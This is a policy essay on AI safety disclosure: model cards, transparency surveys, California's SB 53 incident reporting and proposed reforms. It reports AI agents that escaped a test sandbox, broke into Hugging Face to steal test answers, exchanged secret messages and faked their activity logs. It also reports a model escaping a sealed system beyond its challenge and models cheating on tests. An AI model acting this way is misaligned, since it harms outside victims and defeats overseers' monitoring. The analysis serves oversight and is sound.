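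California's suit against OpenAI suggests that vague assurances also carry some legal risk. Bonta's office has treated general claims about secure testing and robust monitoring as misleading, even though no framework attached a number to them. If the state wins on that point, developers will have to be more careful about making broad assurances. But those claims faced a serious challenge only after a cyberattack on another company, whereas readers could challenge xAI's with just the model's score and the threshold.

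## What can a reader learn from a model card?

A model card should show what a developer found when it tested a particular model, whereas a safety framework sets out what the developer promises to do. Mitchell and co-authors proposed model cards at Google in 2019, with set headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Liang and co-authors later examined 32,111 model cards and found, as other studies have, that the sections on bias, risks and limitations were often underdeveloped.

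Some frontier developers now publish system cards of more than 200 pages, which is long enough to be informative. How much a reader can learn from them depends on whether the reader can interpret the results and whether others could check them.

### What the surveys count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five.

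Part of the fall comes from changes in how the companies were scored. Fifty-five of the questions were new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the researchers made several stricter. They also had less help from the companies. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, which often contained previously unpublished information. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

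The total score is a poor guide to safety disclosure, because a company earns as much for disclosing its water use or organisation chart as for disclosing its tests for dangerous abilities. The answers to particular questions are more useful:

| Subject of the tests | Companies that published results, out of 13 | Companies that also published the code and prompts needed to repeat them |
|---|---|---|
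| What the model can do | 12 | 2 |
| The model's risks | 4 | 1 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

This fits the prediction that developers would be more exact about a model's abilities than about its safeguards, although the index records only whether a company published results, not how exact they were. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help sell a model, while results on risks could help people sue its developer.

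Tests of AI models in general are hard to repeat. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the randomness or maximum length of the model's answers. For 180 pairings of a model and a test, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have given the settings in documents missing from the database, so the true gap could be smaller.

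Readers can rarely compare two reports of the same test. For 98.2% of the pairings in the database, only one party reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

Even finding the relevant passage can be difficult. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names across the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names. They then had language models search for public documents on 50 AI models and grade how fully these covered each topic. The largest gaps were in safety topics. Deception, hallucination (making things up) and child safety were each graded out of four points per model, or 200 points in total. The documents lost 148 points on deception,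 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics and found a similar imbalance. All ten described the quality of the model's data, training or test results, but only one explained what the developer had done to reduce harm. Half the cards came from a list that earlier studies had praised, so ordinary cards may well be worse.

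Among popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the number of safety-related keywords in a model card varies more with the developer than with the number of downloads. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted these keywords in the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, even though more people depend on the more popular models. The developer mattered a good deal. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

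Users of open-weight models therefore don't seem to reward safety documentation enough to change what developers write. This makes it less likely that pressure from customers can replace regulation, though a bank choosing a commercial model may demand more documentation than someone downloading a free one.

### Why covering a topic is not enough

These surveys mostly show whether a developer has covered a topic, which it can do without disclosing anything useful. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". That disclaimer contains safety keywords, but it is true of almost any language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Under a keyword count, a developer could even get credit for stating that it had not tested for biological risks.

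xAI's scores show how much a rating depends on the questions asked. Mamirov and colleagues gave the company about 80%, among the best scores, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The two studies examined different versions of its Grok model, and the second study's index includes many questions about training data and computing power that have little to do with safety. But Wan and colleagues also gave xAI no points for its disclosures on risks or on the safeguards built into the model. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether xAI improved its documents a great deal between the two versions or one standard is much easier to meet.

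Counting topics also undervalues short, exact disclosures. A one-page card covering a single danger would score badly on every survey, but if it reported that the model had helped novices complete most of a dangerous procedure, it would be more useful to a regulator than 50 pages of reassurance.

### One test, read closely

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two names. Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its "CB-2" threshold, which would mean that it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

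Part of the evidence is a test in which the model designs RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified laboratory measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic regards success on this test as an early sign that a model can design biological sequences, an ability that someone making a toxin or a more dangerous virus would need.

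| What a reader needs to know | What Anthropic disclosed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Predicting and designing RNA sequences, with unpublished data that the model could not have memorised | Yes |
| How hard the model was pushed | Eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (fragments of text) | Yes |
| The human baseline | 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology, told to spend no more than two to three hours | Yes |
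| Who ran it | Anthropic ran the model; Dyno Therapeutics, its partner on the test, graded the results by the same rules it had used for people | Yes |
| The result that would have changed the decision | None for this test | No |

Anthropic set two benchmarks of "notable capability". A model passes the lower one if its average score beats 75% of the human participants, and the higher one if its average score beats the best participant's. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design, and one of its attempts at prediction beat every human participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matched top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task.

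Passing a benchmark had no fixed consequence. Anthropic calls the test necessary but insufficient, and based its decision mainly on the opinions of experts who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic doesn't state what would have outweighed them. A reader of this card therefore can't tell whether to expect a different decision if the next model's average score beats the best human's.

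Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses exact thresholds where less depends on them. It treated a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. But these tasks concern known weapons, and Anthropic was already treating its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The high scores therefore confirmed its existing choice of safeguards.

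One sign of danger from automating AI research is AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress. Anthropic reports that it hasn't seen this, but it redacted many of the relevant measurements from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. A reader knows roughly where the limit is but has to take Anthropic's word for how close the company is to it. The evaluator METR did some outside testing on this subject, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own.

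### What outsiders made of it

The level of detail let other people argue with Anthropic. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. For example, only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four. With so few experts, replacing one could noticeably change the result.

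The review also argues that Anthropic may not have pushed the model hard enough on the RNA test. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times more resources than the model, measured by cost. Its own figures suggest a larger gap. A specialist paid $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750 for two to three hours, while the model's million tokens cost about $50, plus something for the graphics processor. The worry is reasonable because models often do better on hard tasks when they can work for longer, although cost is a debatable way to compare a person with a machine.

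Anthropic also ran a version of the test in which Mythos 5.1 had up to 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the standard version understates what it can do with help. But readers can't tell from this result whether the extra time or the earlier reports made the difference.

The review's most serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had outsiders test for other dangers. A decision that relies so heavily on expert opinion is harder for readers to check than one that relies on a score, so the case for an outside assessor is stronger here than for the RNA test, which Dyno graded.

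Anthropic also published results that are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. In one exercise, three teams of generalist biologists and two teams that included plant disease specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

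This counts slightly against the prediction that developers give less detail as results approach a dangerous level. It is one card from one developer, though, and nobody outside the company knows what Anthropic left out.

Much of this detail goes beyond what SB 53 clearly requires. The law requires only a summary, so Anthropic could arguably have complied with a few pages that gave its decision and named the tests. If it published something that short next year because of competition or legal risk, the public would lose most of the useful information in this card, and California might have no grounds to object.

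### Two developers, one danger

System cards are hard to use for comparing developers, even on the same risk, because developers define their thresholds differently. In its July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI rated a model that can operate a computer "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI defines this as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Anthropic's corresponding threshold, CB-1, is about significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

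These definitions are similar but may not be equivalent. A science graduate may not be a novice, and "meaningfully" may not mean the same as "significantly", so a model could cross one threshold and not the other. Both companies also applied their ratings as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice in this way, and Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. A reader can therefore learn from the ratings which safeguards each company turned on, but much less about what either model could do.

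Precaution is still a good policy, because a developer that adds safeguards when in doubt has less reason to insist that its model is harmless, a pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. But the rating then no longer shows whether a model is clearly dangerous or its developer is unsure, so readers have to rely on the underlying test results.

A shared test would help only if both developers ran it in the same way. Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images on which experts average 0.221, and recently updated its version to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if one company's update can reverse the order of its own models, a reader can learn very little from a gap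 of a few points between two companies' cards.

The "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra is more informative. *Path to Astra* defines "Critical" similarly to the top cyber tier in OpenAI's newer framework, but a model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The wording leaves some room for argument, but OpenAI still disclosed something alarming that it had commercial reasons to play down.

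### Late, missing and corrected cards

A card is most useful before people start relying on a model. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results at release. The other nine, including Google, Meta and xAI, did not. Google released an upgrade to Deep Think in February 2026, a week before it published the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gallagher is right that the upgrade ran on that model, this suggests that cards can still arrive late under SB 53.

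A card can also be published on time with important information missing or hard to find. OpenAI published system cards for its latest models without the risk tiers described in its newer framework. In the introduction to its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's high cyber rating. Gallagher points out that OpenAI did not acknowledge until page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. Someone who read only the introduction would have come away thinking that they did.

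Developers also revise cards after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later it listed several corrections, most of them trivial, including to the model name on some charts. OpenAI made a more important revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It clarified which alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as intended) it had built after training the model. It also expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

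Anyone who decided to use Astra in its first week did so without the fuller warning. Still, both companies dated and described their changes, which is better than they often did when revising their safety frameworks. A log of corrections is a reason to trust a card more, since long technical documents nearly always contain mistakes.

### Has SB 53 changed anything?

None of the surveys can show whether SB 53 made model cards more informative. Wan and colleagues and Mamirov and colleagues published theirs in December 2025, before the law took effect. Chae and colleagues collected their cards on 11 January 2026, ten days after it took effect, and many of the models they studied are probably too small for the law to cover. The main figures from Reuel and colleagues, published in June 2026, don't separate earlier results from later ones.

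A fair comparison would assess the same developers' 2025 and 2026 cards using the same questions. The 2025 index could be the baseline if its next edition keeps most of the questions. Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as large developers whose models fall below the computing threshold, because competition and public alarm about AI changed during 2026 too.

### Who could contradict a card?

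Outsiders can try to check a published result by testing the model themselves, but the developer's safeguards may interfere. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate the public version of Anthropic's model. The model refused some of their questions and passed others to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have kept copies for 30 days.

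Anthropic's filters screened for questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering, the subjects on which a reader would most want an independent check. The company has good reason to block these questions, since it can't easily tell a tester from an attacker. But better safeguards also make it harder for the public to check its claims about the underlying model, unless Anthropic gives testers special access.

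David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because few people were better placed to know how the company's tests compared with its published accounts of them. But neither his general complaint about culture nor OpenAI's general reply shows whether any particular card contains a false statement.

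## Do incident reporting laws bring AI incidents to light?

When an AI model does something dangerous, it can show whether its developer's assurances were true, but only if people outside the company hear about it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The first serious test of California's law came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face.

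### Four kinds of incident

All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). An event counts if it fits any of four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
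3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require actual harm. The second covers disasters so large that the state would probably hear about them anyway. The first leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Oddly, the law's whistleblower section has a broader version of the first category that also counts damage to property.

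Only the fourth category can cover a near miss, and it comes with several conditions.

A report to California must contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but doesn't have to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion it detected earlier that week. The company's logs recorded more than 17,000 events. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible.

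Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had deliberately switched off some of their usual safeguards while testing how well they could hack. The models escaped the isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

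OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face went public. Both accounts could be true, since staff can notice unusual activity without knowing that it is part of an attack. The group also reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

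More details emerged after the first announcement. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the attack. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. According to Pho's article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the two groups found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

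SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't notice one, or doesn't recognise it as its own, has nothing to report. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning did not run on the tests involved. A reporting duty can't make up for missing monitors, and it may give a developer a small reason not to install them.

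### Did California's law apply?

Nobody was hurt in the attack, so only the fourth category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and found room for doubt about each.

The first condition is that the models deceived their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have done this, because they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may just have used every available way to solve the problem, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs that METR and Redwood Research later described make deception much more likely, because it is hard to see why an agent would falsify a record of its own activity except to mislead whoever reads it. Proving what an AI system "intended" is still difficult.

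Next, the law requires that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the condition as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad.

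The exclusion fits another case much better. KQED reports that in April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed-off system and sent a message out after a researcher challenged it to do so. Anthropic would have a good argument that this escape was not reportable, because the researcher had asked for it. But the model then went further than the challenge required, and it is less clear whether the exclusion covers behaviour that nobody asked for.

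The last condition, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. The attack caused little financial damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider it far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law's definition. They also point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat, so the attack is not unusual in that respect.

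There is also a reasonable argument that the incident was reportable. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by what the model does, and the listed behaviours include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. OpenAI's models did both. The fourth category requires only that the incident demonstrate a greater risk of the harm, not that the harm happened. A model breaking into a real company without being told to seems like decent evidence of that risk. But the law gives no baseline for "increased" and no amount for "materially", so a developer could plausibly defend either reporting the incident or not reporting it.

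California's officials were more certain than Arnold and Llerena. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office said the law is not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

Snow's opinion does not bind a court, and it predates the findings that METR and Redwood Research published about the logs. But it came from the office that receives the reports. A developer with a similar incident can now point to the opinion as a reason not to report it, and would have a fairly good defence if the Attorney General sued. Governor Newsom seems to have agreed that the law had a gap. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he told officials to consider updating the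 definition to cover "recently reported incidents".

Arnold and Llerena make a more general objection to the fourth category. A developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated. The state wants reports so that it can learn these things, but the developer has to find them out first to know whether it must report.

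### What a report would have added

Suppose that OpenAI had decided the attack was reportable, and had discovered it on 21 July. Its report would have been due by 5 August, weeks before the findings about the logs. Much of what outsiders most wanted to know would not have been in it:

| Question | Must a California report answer it? | What became public anyway |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Yes | A weekend in July, after agents had been exchanging messages since May |
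| Did it involve internal use of a model? | Yes | Yes, an internal test |
| Who was affected? | Not expressly | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services |
| Did the models hide what they did? | Only if this is why the event qualifies | Agents faked parts of their logs |
| How long did the developer take to notice? | No | About a week to connect the attack to its models, according to Not For Private Gain |
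| Did the developer respond properly? | No | Unresolved |

The last question stayed open partly because OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded to the problem. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET, had already called on OpenAI to share "far more details".

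Voluntary disclosure therefore gave the public more information than the law's four items would have, and sooner. But OpenAI made its disclosure after Hugging Face had published its own account, and OpenAI chose what to include. If the models had attacked a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, people outside OpenAI might not have known to ask about the attack.

### Anthropic, Meta and the silent developers

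Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Next Web calls these events "breakouts", but Not For Private Gain says the models were accidentally left in environments that were not sealed off. If so, the models had no barrier to overcome, and the incidents were due more to the companies' mistake than to the models' ingenuity. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

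That same week in July, before Meta disclosed its incident, KQED had named Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had revealed no such events, and warned that their silence did not mean nothing had happened. Unless Meta's incident took place in the few days before the company disclosed it, its silence had been misleading. Meta may not have been hiding anything, since it may have checked its records only after reading about OpenAI.

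The sequence partly fits the unravelling argument, since other developers spoke up once OpenAI had, but a victim started the process. OpenAI also left its own May incident in Germany out of its announcements until reporters found it, so the pressure on developers to disclose was not enough to bring out every incident.

### Why a count of reports says little about danger

A state that receives four incident reports in a year can't tell from this number whether AI models are well behaved. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happened (N), the share that developers detected (d), and the share of detected incidents that they reported (r):

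reports = N × d × r

Suppose one developer has 50 incidents, detects 10% of them and reports 80% of those it detects. Another has five incidents, detects them all and also reports 80%. Both file four reports, although the first had ten times as many incidents. If the first developer then improves its monitoring and detects half of another 50 incidents the next year, it will file 20 reports and look five times as dangerous, even though it has become more careful.

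The same reasoning applies to a report of zero incidents. It could mean that no model did anything alarming, that nobody noticed when one did, or that the developer's lawyers interpreted the fourth category narrowly.

Officials can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported if they have a second source of reports. For example, victims might report ten attacks by AI models, four of which developers had separately reported. If developers reported the same 40% of all attacks, and they reported 12 in total, there were about 30 attacks. Victims and developers together reported 18 different attacks, so about 12 went unreported.

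This method requires the two sources to be independent, and the Hugging Face case suggests they aren't. OpenAI seems to have identified its own models only after the victim spoke up. When victims prompt developers to report, the two lists overlap more than they otherwise would, and the estimate of hidden attacks is too low. The method also misses incidents with no outside victim, such as a model that deceives its developer without leaving the company's network.

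California's online portal accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers. But the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and only allows it to review the public's. Victims may also struggle to write a useful report. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell which model had attacked it, despite its unusual expertise in AI.

Voluntary records don't make up for what the state laws miss. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a public database with more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI, but the database covers only tangible harms from systems already in use. It leaves out near misses and internal tests that go wrong without hurting anyone. The state laws mostly leave out the same events, even though reporting under them is compulsory.

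A regulator could ask a developer how many internal tests it ran and how many of them it monitored, even though nobody can register AI incidents in advance the way researchers register clinical trials. A developer that reports two incidents in 10,000 monitored tests tells the state far more than one that reports two incidents without the number of tests.

### What the agencies have received

By early December 2026, California had published no official count of the incident reports it had received. The page where developers file them, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no figure, and the reports themselves are confidential. The first yearly summary is not due until 2027 and will cover only incidents the office has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most details to keep readers from guessing which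 company a report came from.

Some people in government may know more, because the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. But at the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", which suggests the public had little chance of finding out.

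OpenAI might also have described the attack in its confidential summaries of risk from internal use. But the state must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, so they would not have made the attack public.

In the EU, any public count would have to come from the AI Office, which receives the incident reports. In July, Arnold and Llerena said only that the office "will soon receive" information that might be useful to American officials. The EU could share this information with the United States under a confidentiality agreement, but that would help governments more than the public. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities" about the attack. Those authorities may or may not include the AI Office.

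The attack would probably have fit the EU's categories more easily than California's, because the EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches as well as physical harm. OpenAI might still have disputed whether the rules covered an unreleased model, but one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

In November, the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" when it recommended wider reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It described incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. "Dozens" is far more than the handful of cases with detailed public accounts, but it isn't a count of reports under SB 53. Without a list, outsiders can't tell how many separate events it includes or how serious they were.

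### The case for a high threshold

A low reporting threshold could overwhelm the officials who read the reports, because AI models often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If developers had to report every such trick, officials might easily miss a report of a model breaking into another company's systems.

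A California State Assembly committee analysis described the purpose of the reporting system as tracking "severe or high-risk events". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and co-authors (2026) likewise say that how well SB 53 works will depend partly on how incident information is sorted by urgency. But they also conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An office that receives no reports avoids being overloaded, but it can't track the incidents the system was set up to find.

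Developers might also test less if testing created legal duties. If a company had to report every time a model tried to deceive its testers, it could file fewer reports and look safer by running gentler tests. The exclusion for behaviour that a test is designed to elicit reduces this problem. Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting duties can discourage rigorous testing, but argue that this happens mainly when the law sets no minimum standard for the tests. California's law sets none, so the worry is reasonable there.

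Both arguments are weaker when the incident is an attack on an outside company. Such attacks should be much rarer than cheating on tests, and the victim would clearly want to know who was responsible. A developer that avoided hard tests to escape the reporting duty would also run a considerable risk, because its model's dangerous behaviour might then first appear after release. And a large developer needs almost no effort to write a confidential report with four short items. Arnold and Llerena reasonably suggest that a state can require reports on more kinds of incident when it asks for so little about each one.

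The high threshold also had a political purpose. Newsom had vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 came from hard work with the governor on a bill "that he would sign", and he still considers it strong. With a wider definition, the bill might well not have become law in 2025. That explanation had become less persuasive by the autumn of 2026, when the governor's office and OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, were both asking for a broader law.

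## Which changes in the law would make AI safety disclosures more informative?

If California extended SB 53 to more companies and more kinds of incident but still asked only for summaries and "approaches", most of the extra documents it collected would be vague. Researchers, companies and campaigners have suggested several changes that would instead affect what the documents contain or whether anyone can check them.

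The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report defends the general design of SB 53, which it calls "trust but verify". Ziosi and co-authors describe a system in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. They think this suits AI, which changes so quickly that lawmakers risk either entrenching a bad rule or acting too late. So far, though, California relies much more on trust than on verification, since no official has to read a safety framework. Ziosi and co-authors accept that the state needs better ways to evaluate models, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide.

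### Minimum contents

Lawmakers could list the facts that a disclosure must contain. Current requirements leave the largest gap for models that developers use internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment may have nothing to summarise.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that developers use internally. For example, do the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review? Has the developer tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? Roughly how many employees can use the model? A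 developer could answer most of these questions in one line, and its employees would often know if an answer was false.

Some answers would hurt the developers that give them. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to disclose how much of their computing power goes to internal models, and they acknowledge that this could reveal strategy or push competitors to race. They suggest publishing rounded figures, or giving the details only to regulators. They concede that neither would fully spare a developer the embarrassment of admitting that its models work with little supervision. A voluntary system would fail because the developers with reassuring answers would be the most willing to give them.

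Charnock and colleagues want scores on two public tests of software and research skills, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but note that the best models may be approaching the top of the scale on both. A law that named these tests could be out of date before it took effect. A question about how long models work unsupervised should stay useful for longer. Legislators could therefore specify in the law which facts developers must report about every test, and let an agency update any list of particular tests.

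A duty to report test results could also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it. To prevent this, the law would have to require some testing for each danger. Regular reporting deadlines would help too, because developers would have less reason to rush tests just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores every 90 days or after each major update to an internal model, whichever comes first.

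The last objection is that compliance text may crowd out candid reporting. Once a law defined how much disclosure was enough, Anthropic's lawyers might want to cut everything else from its system cards. Legislators can reduce this risk, though not eliminate it, by keeping the required part to a page or two and continuing to excuse reasonable opinions given in good faith.

Even a short list of changes would face opposition. California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

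### A list of every change

Zhu found that developers had omitted or only partly identified 64% of the material changes to their frameworks, and proposes that the law require them to list every such change. SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes, but a developer could try to justify 80 changes with one general paragraph.

Developers and their critics will disagree about which changes are material. The law could avoid much of this argument by also requiring a marked-up copy, or redline. Software can produce one in minutes, and anyone could then check the developer's list against it. But if the developer reorganises the document, almost every line will appear to have changed, so the list should give each old commitment beside the new one and state whether the new one requires more or less.

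Requiring developers to list each commitment they weaken is probably the easiest of these reforms to comply with, since a developer already knows what it changed. The main risk is that companies will make fewer firm promises or put off sensible revisions to avoid announcing a weakening. SB 53 already creates some of that pressure by making frameworks enforceable. A list would add embarrassment, but developers could still revise their frameworks.

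### Independent audits

A list of changes can't show whether a developer follows its framework. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to examine models, training processes and internal records, and to interview staff. The auditors would check the developer's claims, judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's. These audits would go well beyond the Illinois compliance audit.

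This kind of access can uncover problems that readers of a public document would not find. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic cooperated, so the case doesn't show how well an auditor would do at a company with something to hide.

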